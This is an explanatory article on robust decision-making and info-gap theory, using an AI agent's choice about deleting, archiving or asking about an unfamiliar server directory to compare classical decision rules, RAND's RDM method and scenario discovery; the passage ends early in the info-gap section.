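# Robust decision-making and info-gap theory as models for AI agents' caution in unfamiliar situations

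## Choosing an action when probabilities are missing

Robust decision-making and info-gap theory are two methods for choosing among actions when nobody can give trustworthy probabilities for their outcomes. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed robust decision-making (RDM) around 2000 to test plans against many simulated futures and revise them. Info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, measures how wrong an estimate could be before an action stops meeting its requirement. Users of either method look for an action with acceptable results under many assumptions, and they accept that another action would do better if the forecast they favour came true.

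Analysts developed these methods for public policy and engineering, but AI agents now face the same problem. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal set by a person and chooses its own steps. For example, it might run a command on a computer, read the result and decide what to run next. Eventually such an agent will encounter a situation unlike anything in its training or past work, where its sense of what usually happens is of little use.

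A natural response to missing probabilities is novelty-triggered caution, a rule by which an agent demands more safety from its actions the less familiar its situation is. Suppose the agent has a novelty score that runs from 0 for completely familiar surroundings to 1 for completely strange ones. When the score is near 0, the agent may act on its best guess, but as it approaches 1, the agent should prefer an action that stays tolerable if the guess is wrong. This rule does not settle which action to choose, because "more safety" can mean several things that do not all lead to the same action.

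### A directory on an unfamiliar server

An operator tells an agent to free disk space on a server where it has never worked. The agent finds a large old directory. It can delete the directory, archive it (move it to cheaper storage, from which anyone can restore it) or ask the owner and wait for a reply. The files may be leftovers from a finished project. A job that runs once a month may read them. Or they may be the only copy of some records. Decision theorists call these possibilities states, and they put the value of each action in each state into a table:

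| | Leftovers | Monthly job reads them | Only copy of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delete** | 10 | −5 | −100 |
| **Archive** | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| **Ask** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The numbers are illustrative, but each has a reason. Deleting leftovers is what the operator wanted. Deleting the monthly job's files does damage that somebody can repair, but deleting the only copy of records is irreversible. Archiving is nearly as good as deleting if the files are leftovers, does little harm if they are records that people seldom open, and is a nuisance if the monthly job fails and somebody has to restore its input. Asking leads to the right outcome in every state, but it causes a delay and takes up the owner's time.

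If the agent knew the probability of each state, it could multiply each payoff by the probability of its state, add up each row and take the action with the highest total, its expected utility. Ignoring the monthly job for now, let *r* be the chance that the files are the only copy of records. Deleting then has an expected utility of 10 − 110*r* and archiving 8 − 2*r*, so deleting is better only while *r* is below 1/54, or about 1.9%. An agent that knows the server well might be able to tell whether *r* is 1%, in which case it should delete, or 3%, in which case it should archive. An agent that arrived ten minutes ago cannot, and its best guess does not help much, because an error of two percentage points is enough to turn the right action into a serious mistake.

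### Degrees of not knowing

Economists speak of *risk* when the probabilities of the outcomes are known, and of *uncertainty* when they are not. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, a philosophical study of decision-making under deep uncertainty, credit the distinction to Frank Knight, who drew it in 1921. The agent would face risk if it had a log of what happened to ten thousand directories of this kind, and good reason to think that the new directory resembles them.

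*Ambiguity* means that the evidence does not single out one probability distribution. The agent would face ambiguity if its log showed forty directories without records, because that log is reasonably consistent with both a 1% and a 3% chance of records.

*Deep uncertainty* is a wider term for situations in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that links actions to outcomes, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes. The server's operator and the owner of the records might well disagree about whether −100 is the right value. In an encyclopedia entry on the subject, Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel quote the analyst Quade's 1989 remark that uncertainties that can be treated statistically are "among the least of our worries", because uncertainty about the state of the world and about human behaviour far outweighs them.

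The most influential scale of uncertainty comes from *Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003), which was written for analysts who use computer models to advise governments. The scale runs from determinism, the unattainable ideal of knowing everything precisely, down through four levels.

- *Statistical uncertainty* is any uncertainty that statistical terms describe adequately, such as measurement error.
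- *Scenario uncertainty* means that there is a range of possible outcomes but that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them well enough to give any one of them a probability.
- *Recognised ignorance* means that people know neither how the parts of the system depend on one another nor its statistics, and have only a weak basis even for writing scenarios.
- *Total ignorance* is the state of not knowing that one does not know.

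The server table describes scenario uncertainty because it lists three possibilities but gives no frequencies. Borrowing frequencies from other servers would treat the problem as statistical. Walker and colleagues warn that an analyst who attends only to statistical uncertainty implicitly assumes that the data represent the circumstances in which people will use the model. An agent in unfamiliar surroundings has particular reason to doubt that assumption. The scale has no separate level for ambiguity. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest adding a level between statistical and scenario uncertainty, for cases where the evidence supports a set of probability distributions but no single member of it. They would count that level and everything deeper as ambiguity.

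The bottom of the scale overlaps with what philosophers and economists call *unawareness*, the failure to conceive of a state, action or outcome that matters to the decision. The directory might be a link to a disk on another machine, where a different team is working. If the agent never thinks of this possibility, the table has no column for it, and a rule that works from the table cannot add one. Researchers in many fields have named this gap separately. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) list, among others, "unforeseen contingencies" and "unknowledge" in economics, "state space uncertainty" in philosophy and "bolts from the blue" in management theory.

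For the deeper levels of uncertainty, Walker and colleagues recommend either robust plans, which succeed in a variety of circumstances, or adaptive plans, which the planner can easily change. They borrow a contrast between two expeditions to illustrate the problem. James Cook could chart his course around the globe years in advance, while Lewis and Clark, crossing the unexplored western United States, expected forks in the road without knowing where or when they would meet them. Ask has a 5 in every column, so it looks like a robust plan. Archive is somewhat like an adaptive plan, since anyone can undo it. The advice therefore rules out deleting but doesn't choose between asking and archiving.

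### What the classical rules recommend

Around 1950, mathematicians and economists proposed several rules for choosing an action from a table without probabilities. They called the problem a game against nature. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compares the rules by the axioms each one satisfies. The server table is small enough that every rule can be applied to it by hand.

Under **maximin**, the agent chooses the action whose worst outcome is best. According to *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, Abraham Wald adapted the rule from John von Neumann's game theory by treating nature as an adversary that always picks the worst state for the agent. The worst payoffs, or security levels, are −100 for delete, 2 for archive and 5 for ask, so the agent asks. Maximin is practical for an agent with unreliable payoff estimates because it depends only on the order of the payoffs, as the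 definition in *Principles of Choice in Games Against Nature* makes explicit. The agent would still ask if the −100 were −10 or −1,000,000.

Maximin can let a single state determine the decision. A central objection to it, as Puppe and Schlag (2006) describe it, is that it concentrates on the state with the lowest payoffs "regardless of how low these are". The server example could include a fourth state, in which the disk is about to fail and destroy nearly everything whatever the agent does. The payoffs in this state are −110 if the agent deletes the directory, because the freed space lets a last backup run a little longer, −111 if it archives and −112 if it asks. Every action's worst outcome is now in this state, so an agent using maximin deletes the directory. It risks destroying the only copy of the records to gain one point in a state where almost everything is lost anyway. Puppe and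 Schlag show that the axioms behind maximin single it out only when the ranges of payoffs in the different states overlap. If some states are always worse than all the others, a rule that ignores those states also satisfies the axioms.

**Minimax regret**, which Leonard Savage put forward in 1951, replaces payoffs with regrets. Regret is the gap, in a given state, between an action's payoff and the best payoff available there. The best payoffs on the server are 10, 5 and 6, which gives:

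| Regret | Leftovers | Monthly job | Only copy | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Delete** | 0 | 10 | 106 | 106 |
| **Archive** | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Ask** | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The agent takes the action whose largest regret is smallest, which is archiving. Asking loses because of its regret of 5 in the first column, where the agent has bothered the owner over rubbish. That 5 is the difference between the payoff from asking and the 10 that deleting would have earned. If the operator withdraws permission to delete, the best payoff for leftovers drops to 8, the largest regret of asking drops to 3, and archiving and asking tie. The choice between them therefore depended on the option to delete, which the agent would never have taken under this rule. Some theorists regard this as a plain defect. One could answer that regret is about forgone opportunities, and that an opportunity has to be available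 to be forgone. Either way, an engineer who gives an agent this rule should expect a change in its permissions to change its behaviour in places that seem unrelated.

**Equal weighting** goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace. When the agent has no reason to think one state more likely than another, it gives each the same probability and maximises expected utility. The averages are −31.7 for delete, 5.3 for archive and 5 for ask, so the agent archives. However, describing the same possibilities differently can change this choice. If the middle state is divided into "a monthly job on this server reads the files" and "a monthly job on another machine reads them", with the same payoffs in both, the average for archive falls to 4.5 while ask stays at 5. The agent now asks, even though nothing on the disk has changed. Many theorists consider this dependence on how the states are divided fatal to Laplace's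 rule. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, disagrees, for a reason that is easier to see after the next rule has been introduced.

**Hurwicz's rule** looks at the best case as well as the worst. Leonid Hurwicz proposed it in 1951 for evidence so sparse that it allows no probabilities at all, as *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts. The agent fixes a weight α between 0 and 1 for the best case and scores each action as

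α × (best payoff) + (1 − α) × (worst payoff).

Ask scores 5 whatever the weight α, archive scores 2 + 6α, and delete scores 110α − 100. At α = 0 the rule is maximin. Ask scores highest until α passes 0.5, then archive does until about 0.98, and delete does above that. The weight expresses how hopeful the agent should be and doesn't estimate anything about the server. A designer could therefore use it in an obvious way to make the agent more cautious in novel situations, by lowering α as the novelty score rises. The designer would still have to decide how fast to lower it, and the crossing point at 0.5 is specific to this table.

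Hurwicz's score also does not depend on any payoff between the best and the worst. Archive's payoff of 6 in the third state could be 2.1 or 7.9 and the score would be the same. Hurwicz showed that this follows from requirements that seem reasonable. A rule's ranking should not depend on how finely the states are divided or, when nothing is known about their probabilities, on which state carries which payoff. Suppose one action pays 8, 2, 2 in the three states and another pays 2, 8, 8. Each action pays the same in the last two states, so the agent can merge those states and compare 8, 2 with 2, 8. These are the same payoffs in a different order, so the rule must rank the two actions equal. It must also rank 2, 8, 8 equal to its reordering 8, 2, 8, so 8, 2, 2 and 8, 2, 8 are equal too. Archive's actual payoffs, 8, 2, 6, are never worse than 8, 2, 2 and never better than 8, 2, 8, so archive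 must rank equal to both, and would do so with any third payoff from 2 to 8.

An action with payoffs of 8, 2, 8 across three states seems better than one with payoffs of 8, 2, 2, since it does at least as well in every state and better in one. Gustafsson proves that no rule can prefer such an action and also meet four other conditions. The rule would have to ignore how people divide the states, ignore which of two equally obscure states has which payoff, rank options consistently when new ones are added, and keep its rankings transitive (if *x* is at least as good as *y* and *y* as *z*, then *x* is at least as good as *z*). Maximin and Hurwicz's rule fail the first of these five conditions, preferring the better action, and minimax regret fails both that condition and the one about added options. Gustafsson concludes that every plausible rule will be sensitive to how the states are divided,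 so this standard objection to Laplace's rule applies to its rivals as well.

He does not claim to have solved the underlying problem, which is a practical one for an agent. Either a person or the agent itself has to write the list of states. If the list has three states in which the files matter and one in which they are junk, equal weighting gives a 75% chance that they matter.

**The domain criterion** is to choose the action that is best in the largest number of futures. On the server, three actions tie, because delete is best for leftovers, ask for the monthly job and archive for the only copy. In Martin Starr's original version from the 1960s, the agent should choose the action that maximises expected utility under the largest share of all possible probability distributions. Mogensen and Thorstad discuss this version because RDM's developers cite it as an inspiration.

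Counting the share of distributions under which each action is best breaks the tie. Each distribution over the three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with certainty of each state at a corner. Asking is best in the region around the monthly-job corner, which reaches halfway along one side and three quarters of the way along the other, and so covers 1/2 × 3/4, or 37.5%, of the triangle. Deleting is best in about 0.4% of the triangle, at the leftovers corner, and archiving is best in the remaining 62%. The result is informative, especially about deleting, but it depends on weighting every distribution equally. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that this repeats Laplace's assumption at a higher level, by assigning a uniform probability over probabilities.

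### Settling for good enough

Under all of these rules, the agent maximizes or minimizes something. The economist Herbert Simon suggested dropping that goal. In his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, he doubted that real decision-makers have the knowledge, settled preferences and computational skill that economists had assumed. He replaced the maximum with an aspiration level, which he defined as the "boundary between what is considered satisfactory and unsatisfactory" (quoted in Competition Policy International's introduction to a reprint). A person who *satisfices*, in Simon's word, looks for an option on the satisfactory side of that boundary. According to Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon*, people do this because information about the alternatives is costly and because nobody can know the consequences of many decisions.

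When the state is unknown, an action may meet a set standard in some states and miss it in others. A natural extension is *robust satisficing*, which means choosing the action that meets the standard under the widest range of assumptions. Philosophers dispute whether this aim is rational or merely convenient. In the server example, which has three states and no probabilities, it means counting the states in which each action meets the standard.

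| Standard | Delete | Archive | Ask | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Ask |
| At least 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Archive |
| At least 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Delete |

Raising the standard by one point moves the agent from asking to archiving. Asking pays 5 in every state, so it goes from meeting the standard everywhere to meeting it nowhere, and the count ignores how narrowly it misses. The last row is more worrying. An operator who sets a high standard, perhaps believing it will make the agent careful, gets the most reckless action on the list. Only deleting can reach 9, and the count treats a loss of 100 as no worse than the 5 from asking. A separate floor would prevent this, because an agent that first discards any action with a negative payoff in any state would rule out deleting. But then no remaining action reaches 9, and somebody has to lower the standard or tell the agent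 what to do when no action meets it.

The agent deletes the directory only if it is almost completely optimistic or has a standard that only a gamble can meet, at least while the table keeps its original three columns. The rules disagree about whether to archive or ask. Maximin and a standard of 5 lead the agent to ask the owner, while minimax regret, equal weighting and a standard of 6 lead it to archive the directory without asking anyone. The facts about the server are the same in every case, so without probabilities the action depends on the choice of rule and standard. An instruction to be more careful in unfamiliar situations doesn't determine either one.

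## Robust decision-making as RAND developed it

An analyst who applies maximin or minimax regret starts with a finished table and uses it to choose an action. RDM's developers put most of their effort into the table. They wanted to fill it with hundreds or thousands of futures, find what the futures where a plan fails have in common, and use that to design a better plan.

The method grew out of a dispute about combat simulations. RAND invested heavily in these computer models in the early 1980s, hoping to inform American decisions about weapons and strategy. Lempert (2019) recounts in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that colleagues who distrusted the models challenged the modellers to predict the Falklands War in 1982, after Argentine forces had landed on the islands and while a British task force was sailing there. Everyone knew which forces each side had, and the long voyage left time for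 analysis. The modellers declined, replying that their simulations existed to provide insight. The sceptics wondered how insight could be useful if it came from a model whose predictions nobody could trust.

Steve Bankes, a computer scientist at RAND, offered an answer in 1993 by distinguishing two kinds of model. A *consolidative* model gathers the known facts into one package, which can stand in for the real system once somebody has validated it. An *exploratory* model works out the consequences of many assumptions without favouring any of them. In the earlier server example, a consolidative model would predict when the owner of the old directory will answer a message. An exploratory model would compute what happens to the files if the owner answers tomorrow, next month or never. Nobody could validate the exploratory model as a forecast, but it could still show that a plan would lose data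 whenever the owner took a long holiday.

Lempert and Steven Popper, two of RDM's developers, trace the method to the early 1990s, when Lempert was working on climate change, Popper on eastern Europe's move from communism to markets, and Bankes on the uses of imperfect models. Lempert concedes that running a model many times "is not profound". The value comes from the questions analysts ask about the whole collection of runs. He also thinks the sceptics of 1982 should instead have asked whether the simulations could help the British decide which forces to bring and how to use them.

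### Agreeing on a decision without agreeing on a forecast

RDM's developers describe most quantitative advice as "agree-on-assumptions" or "predict-then-act". The parties to a decision first agree on how likely different futures are, and an analyst then ranks the options. Parties who cannot agree on a forecast argue about projections and never get to the options, while those who agree on a wrong one may choose a plan that fails. Under an "agree-on-decisions" approach, the analyst starts from a proposed plan and looks for the assumptions under which it would fail. The parties can then accept or change the plan while still disagreeing about the future.

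A dispute over terrorism insurance shows the difference. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering American commercial property against terrorism. Congress responded by passing a law that committed the federal government to compensate insurers for losses from very large attacks. In 2007 Congress had to decide whether to renew the law, and wanted to know whether it saved taxpayers money. That depended partly on how much a future Congress would pay uninsured owners after an attack. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury assumed they would be paid nothing, and estimated that the law would be costly.

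*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND instead ran a model over thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain inputs. Whether the law saved money depended most on two of them, the likelihood of an attack with losses above $40 billion and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. The law saved money over a wide range of both, and the two agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had assumed almost any level of compensation other than zero. Congress renewed the law. RAND says its analysis contributed significantly to the debate, though this is its own assessment.

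### The five steps

An RDM analysis has five steps: framing the decision, running strategies across futures, analyzing vulnerabilities, analyzing trade-offs, and searching for new futures and strategies. Participants often go back to an earlier step when they learn something.

One good example is RAND's work with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California. In 2005 the agency drew up a long-range plan to increase its use of groundwater by 75% and of recycled water by 600%, without considering climate change. RAND helped it re-examine the plan two years later.

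During framing, the people with a stake in the decision list what they can do, what they cannot control and what they care about. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) organises this information under four letters, XLRM.

| | Meaning | Water plan | Old directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X**, exogenous uncertainties | Factors outside the decision-maker's control | Future climate, cost of imported water, success of recycling | When the owner answers, when somebody needs the files |
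| **L**, policy levers | Available actions, alone or combined | Groundwater, recycling, storage, help for consumers who save water | Delete, archive, ask |
| **R**, relationships | How actions and uncertainties lead to outcomes | A simulation of the region's water system | What breaks when a file disappears |
| **M**, measures | Standards for judging the outcomes | Cost of the plan plus cost of shortages | Space freed, data lost, the owner's time |

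The measures can be absolute, such as a legal limit on pollution, or relative, such as regret. Absolute measures suit a decision-maker who has to meet a fixed standard. Relative measures are more useful when some futures are so bad that every plan does poorly in them. In the failing-disk example, the agent could tell from a regret of one or two points that its choice hardly mattered.

Next, analysts run each strategy in each future. A future is one complete set of values for the uncertain factors, and RAND used 200 of them for the water plan. Lempert, Popper and Bankes recommend anything from hundreds to millions of scenarios, chosen for variety. They hope that one will resemble what happens closely enough to be useful in choosing a plan. That is a lot to expect, because a factor that nobody lists under X stays the same in every run.

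In the vulnerability analysis, analysts look for what the failures have in common. The agency counted the water plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures, but this does not mean it had a 60% chance of failing, since nobody claimed to know how likely each future was. RAND then found that only three of the six uncertain factors mattered, and only in combination. Costs were high if precipitation fell by at least 10%, the share of it seeping into the region's aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

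The trade-off analysis compares strategies in the scenarios that the vulnerability analysis identified. Analysts can bring probabilities back in at this point by plotting how well each strategy does as the dangerous scenario becomes more likely, then reading off the likelihood at which one strategy overtakes another. The 1.9% threshold for deleting the directory is an example. An agent may be unable to estimate the chance that the files are the only copy of some records, but still be confident that it cannot rule out a 2% chance. The water agency had no better data on costs, so its main trade-off was between the number of futures in which a plan failed and the difficulty of carrying out that plan.

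Finally, the participants look for better strategies, or for new futures in which their current strategies might fail. RAND tested a version of the water plan that kept the same first actions but had the agency compare projected supply and demand every five years and take corrective action if the gap grew too large. This change alone reduced the number of futures in which the plan failed from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose to add more recycling and more storage of surplus water, which reduced the number to 25. Most of the improvement therefore came from the rule for checking and correcting the plan, and it depends on the agency actually taking corrective action when the rule calls for it.

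Computers can also help invent plans. Lempert reports that analysts studying the Colorado River basin worked out the best portfolio of actions for each of many futures, then looked at which actions recurred. A plan could begin with the actions that were in the best portfolio for most futures and leave the others until it was clearer which future had arrived.

### Finding the futures in which a plan fails

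The water managers could remember three conditions much more easily than 120 simulated failures. Analysts find such conditions through *scenario discovery*, a statistical search for what separates the futures in which a plan fails from those in which it succeeds. They often use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), an algorithm that Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999.

Suppose the agent on the server plans to archive the directory, message the owner, and delete the archived copy at the end of day 60 unless the owner has objected or somebody has asked for the files. An analyst tests this plan in 100 futures in which the files do matter. The owner answers on day 10, 20, and so on up to day 100, and somebody next needs the files on one of the same ten days, with one future for each combination. The plan fails if the files are gone when somebody needs them, which happens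 in the 16 futures where both dates fall after day 60. Suppose it also fails in four other scattered futures, where a fault destroys the archived copy.

PRIM begins with a box that contains all 100 futures. It tries cutting a thin slice from each side of the box, which here means dropping the earliest or latest date for either event. It keeps the cut that leaves the highest proportion of failures inside, then repeats the process on the smaller box. Each box has a *coverage*, the share of all failures that lie inside it, and a *density*, the share of the futures inside it that are failures.

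| Box | Futures inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All futures | 100 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Owner answers on day 20 or later, files needed on day 20 or later | 81 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Owner answers on day 70 or later, files needed on day 20 or later | 36 | 17 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Owner answers on day 70 or later, files needed on day 70 or later | 16 | 16 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

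Coverage starts at 1 and falls as the cuts remove failures, while density rises. The analyst has to decide where to stop. The box in the third row contains one more failure than the last box, but it also contains 19 futures in which the plan works. The documentation for TMIP-EMAT, a software package for exploratory modelling, compares this choice to the trade-off between false negatives and false positives. If the agent later used the box as a warning, low coverage would mean missed failures and low density would mean false alarms.

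An analyst could have worked out the last box by reading the agent's plan. That is much harder with the 17 inputs of the terrorism-insurance model, and the results are usually less tidy. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software tutorial, works through 882 cases, of which 89 are of interest. PRIM's first box contains 45 cases, all of interest, so its density is 1.0. But its coverage is only 0.51, so anyone who planned around this box would miss about half the cases of interest, and would still have to keep track of conditions on six inputs.

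The algorithm removes little data at each cut so that an early mistake does not discard too many useful cases. The tutorial sets the parameter that controls cut size to 0.1, and lower values remove less data each time. A box also fits some sets of failures poorly. If a plan fails whenever the sum of two delays exceeds 100 days, the failing futures form a triangle, and any box will either miss some of them or include many successes. For this reason, analysts sometimes transform the inputs before running the algorithm.

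### Load-bearing assumptions and signposts

PRIM uses simulated results to find a plan's weaknesses. RDM's developers also borrowed a way to find weaknesses by examining the plan itself. It came from assumption-based planning, an older RAND method that James Dewar and colleagues developed to help the US Army adjust its plans after the Cold War.

Planners start from the written plan and identify its *load-bearing assumptions*, the ones that would make the plan fail if they were false. They then ask which of these are vulnerable, meaning that they could fail during the life of the plan. The agent's 60-day plan assumes that anybody who cares about the files will speak up within 60 days. This assumption is vulnerable because people take long leave and some jobs run once a year. The plan also assumes that the archive will preserve whatever the agent puts in it, which is safer but not certain.

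The planners can respond in several ways. A *shaping action* makes an assumption less likely to fail. For example, the agent could message the owner's whole team so that one absence matters less. A *hedging action*, such as keeping a second copy of the files on another machine, prepares for the assumption failing anyway. A *signpost* is an observation, chosen in advance, that the decision-maker will treat as a signal to change course, such as nobody having answered the message by day 60.

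An *adaptive strategy* combines a planned sequence of actions with signposts and the actions to take if those signposts appear. The agent can make its plan adaptive by adding the rule "if nobody has answered by day 60, keep the archived copy until somebody does". In the analyst's 100 futures, this rule prevents all 16 failures in PRIM's last box. It doesn't help with the four archive faults, for which the agent would need the second copy. The drawback is that whenever an owner is slow to reply, the agent now stores directories for longer, including ones that nobody will ever need.

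A signpost helps only if it appears while the decision-maker can still act on it. The rule works because archiving keeps the files for 60 days. If the agent had started by deleting the directory, it could have learned from the same signpost that it had made a mistake, but it could not have recovered the files.

### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

One of the first full applications of these ideas was to climate policy. In *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, Robalino and Lempert (2000) asked whether governments should subsidise low-emission energy technology as well as tax carbon. Economic theory suggests that a tax alone is more efficient unless markets fail. Robalino and Lempert wanted to know how large such failures would have to be to justify a subsidy, at a time when nobody could measure them well.

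They built a simulation of a world economy in which many producers choose among high-, medium- and low-emission energy sources, such as coal, gas and renewables. The producers differ in how they weigh cost against performance and in how much they dislike risk. They learn about a new technology by asking earlier users, and its price may fall as more producers adopt it. An early adopter can therefore make the technology cheaper and more familiar for everyone else without earning anything for doing so. A subsidy could be worth its cost if it persuades enough producers to adopt early.

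The model had more than 40 parameters, 30 of which Lempert (2019) describes as deeply uncertain. Robalino and Lempert set plausible ranges from the economic literature and required the model to match the energy market shares and emissions of 1995. They also ruled out any future in which a new technology went from 1% to 50% of the market in less than 20 years, faster than any previous energy technology. They then used a genetic algorithm, a search procedure that repeatedly varies and recombines its better candidates, to find 1,611 sets of inputs that satisfied these constraints. These sets all matched the 1995 data, but their projections of annual carbon emissions over the following century still ranged from about 1 billion tons to more than 30 billion.

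The strategies they compared were a tax only, a subsidy only, and a combination of the two. Lempert's later account adds a fourth, taking no action. The tax and the subsidy were both adaptive:

- The tax started at $100 per ton of carbon and rose by 5% a year, but went back to its starting level if the world economy stopped growing.
- The subsidy started at 40% of the cost of low-emission technology. It ended for good once that technology had more than half the market, or if it had failed to reach 20% after 15 years.

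The subsidy's rules give the government one signpost for success and another for failure. Robalino and Lempert set every input to its average value, found the best version of the tax and of the subsidy separately, and then combined them. Early tests suggested that the results did not depend much on this shortcut.

Running every strategy in every future would have taken too long and produced results in too many dimensions to interpret. The researchers therefore used a statistical regression on the 1,611 futures to find which inputs most influenced the market share of low-emission technology in 2045. A later RDM study might use PRIM for this step. They concentrated on four of the influential inputs: how fast the technology's price falls with use, how many other users each producer consults, how much the producers' preferences differ, and how strongly they dislike risk. They added the damage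 from climate change as a fifth input. The researchers then ran the strategies on a grid of values for these five inputs, holding all the others at their averages.

They measured each strategy's regret at each point on the grid, with the present value of economic output from 1995 to 2045 as the payoff. The tax alone did best where prices fell little with use and producers learned little from one another and had similar preferences. The tax and subsidy together did better once the price declines, learning and differences in preferences were more than negligible. The subsidy alone was never a viable policy.

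Some of the detailed results would have been hard to guess. With moderate values for the other inputs, the tax alone did better than the combination of tax and subsidy when all producers had the same preferences, because there was no especially keen group for a subsidy to reach. The combination's advantage grew quickly as preferences diverged, then levelled off once the differences were large. Risk aversion had a more complicated effect. Producers with little risk aversion adopted the technology readily, and a cheap subsidy sped up their adoption. Highly risk-averse producers might have been put off for years by a few bad early experiences, so an expensive subsidy was worth paying. The tax alone did relatively well when risk aversion was moderate.

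Robalino and Lempert could not say how likely each of these worlds was, so they calculated the likelihoods at which a policymaker should switch from one strategy to the other. They found that about a one-in-three chance (odds of 1:2) that the wider benefits of early adoption are important would be enough to favour the combination. Somebody who thinks these benefits probably don't matter could therefore still support the subsidy as a hedge. However, the calculation has a hidden assumption, because the researchers gave one weight to the world without such benefits and divided the rest equally among five worlds with increasingly strong ones. This reintroduced equal weighting, and a different division would have produced different odds.

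The grid covered only a small part of the possibilities, so the researchers next tried to disprove their conclusion. They used a genetic algorithm to search the full range of inputs for futures in which the tax alone beats the combination, examining about 5,000 points. Besides cases like those on the grid, the search found futures in which producers learned nothing from one another, or learned little and had identical preferences. These fit the original explanation. It also found futures in which higher energy costs do not slow economic growth. A carbon tax is then almost free while the subsidy still costs something, which explains the exception, although the five chosen inputs could not have revealed it. At some other points, the results varied too much between runs to show which strategy was better. The researchers acknowledge that such a search cannot guarantee that no other exceptions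 exist.

It also could not test the equations that all the runs shared. In an earlier version of the model, climate damage depended on each year's emissions instead of the carbon accumulated in the atmosphere, and the results were less favourable to the combination. Robalino and Lempert call their models and data very crude, and say that their simulation of learning, in which producers consult others at random, is almost certainly a poor picture of real networks. They think the study gives reason to take subsidies seriously but does not show how large a subsidy should be.

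### What the method leaves to people

In RDM, people propose strategies and a computer searches for exceptions, meaning futures in which those strategies do badly. Lempert, Popper and Bankes divide the work this way because people are good at noticing patterns and inventing solutions, but also neglect inconvenient facts and talk themselves into bad arguments. A computer can work through the consequences of a long list of assumptions without favoring the plan it is testing.

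RDM's developers want people, not the computer, to make the decision. Lempert says that the computer should support deliberation and should not serve "as a device for recommending a particular ordering of strategies". He defines a robust strategy as one that performs well, compared with the alternatives, over a wide range of plausible futures, but accepts that there are many ways to measure this and that they can rank the same strategies differently. RDM analysts commonly use some form of the domain criterion, for example by choosing the strategy whose regret stays below a threshold in the most futures. Lempert thinks that no criterion is best in all circumstances, and that the participants should often choose one during framing. RDM therefore leaves the people involved to settle the disagreement between the rules that favour asking the owner and those that favour archiving. They choose a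 rule openly, and can change their minds when they see its consequences.

RAND still uses the method mainly for public planning. It lists water resources, energy and coastal resilience as current areas of work, and RAND's *Planning for an Uncertain Future* offers to help governments find "low-regret" infrastructure investments. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) still demonstrates the method with the tax and subsidy study. If anything, Lempert now puts more emphasis on the people affected by decisions. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that experts should use several models and work out solutions with those people, because reliance on predictions can undermine public trust.

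A water agency can hold workshops over many months before it builds anything, while an AI agent dealing with a full disk may have only minutes. Unless the agent asks somebody, it also has to propose the plan, identify the futures in which the plan might fail, and decide which failures are acceptable, all by itself.

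## Info-gap theory and the question of how wrong an estimate may be

Info-gap theory requires much less work than RDM. The decision-maker starts from one estimate instead of hundreds of simulated futures, and calculates how wrong that estimate could be before an action no longer meets the decision-maker's requirement. An agent could do this in a few minutes if it has an estimate and knows its requirement.

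The theory began in engineering. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, introduces it with a beam supported at both ends. The engineer can estimate the load on the beam but doesn't know how far the true load might exceed that estimate. If the beam fails at 1,000 newtons per metre and the engineer expects 600, the load can exceed the estimate by 400 newtons per metre before the beam fails. The engineer can compare this margin with that of a shorter or stronger beam without knowing how likely any particular load is.

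In *Managing innovation dilemmas* (2019), Ben-Haim defines an *info-gap* as the disparity between what somebody knows and what they need to know to make a responsible decision. He acknowledges in *Innovation Dilemmas, Design Optimization, and Info-Gaps* (2016) that people with reliable models do not need info-gap theory and can look for the best outcome. He intends it for people whose models may have major flaws they cannot yet see.

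### An estimate surrounded by sets

An info-gap analysis has three components: a model of the system, a requirement, and a model of the uncertainty.

The system model links actions to outcomes. In the server example, a single number *u* can replace the table's three states. It measures how much other systems depend on the old directory, and 0 means that nothing does. The agent looks around and estimates that *u* is 1, perhaps because it has found one script that reads the files and that somebody could easily repair. The payoffs are:

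- **Delete:** 15 − 5*u*
- **Archive:** 9 − *u*
- **Ask:** 5

If the estimate is right, these come to 10, 8 and 5, as in the leftovers column of the original table. Each further unit of dependence subtracts 5 points if the agent has deleted the directory but only 1 point if it has archived it. One number is enough to show how the method works, though it cannot represent everything in that table. For example, archiving was a good way to treat the only copy of some records but a poor way to treat files that a monthly job needed.

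The requirement is a payoff, *r*, that the agent must reach.

The uncertainty model is a family of sets around the estimate. Each set has its own *horizon of uncertainty*, *h*, which is the distance by which the truth may differ from the estimate:

U(*h*) = { *u* ≥ 0 : |*u* − 1| ≤ *h* }

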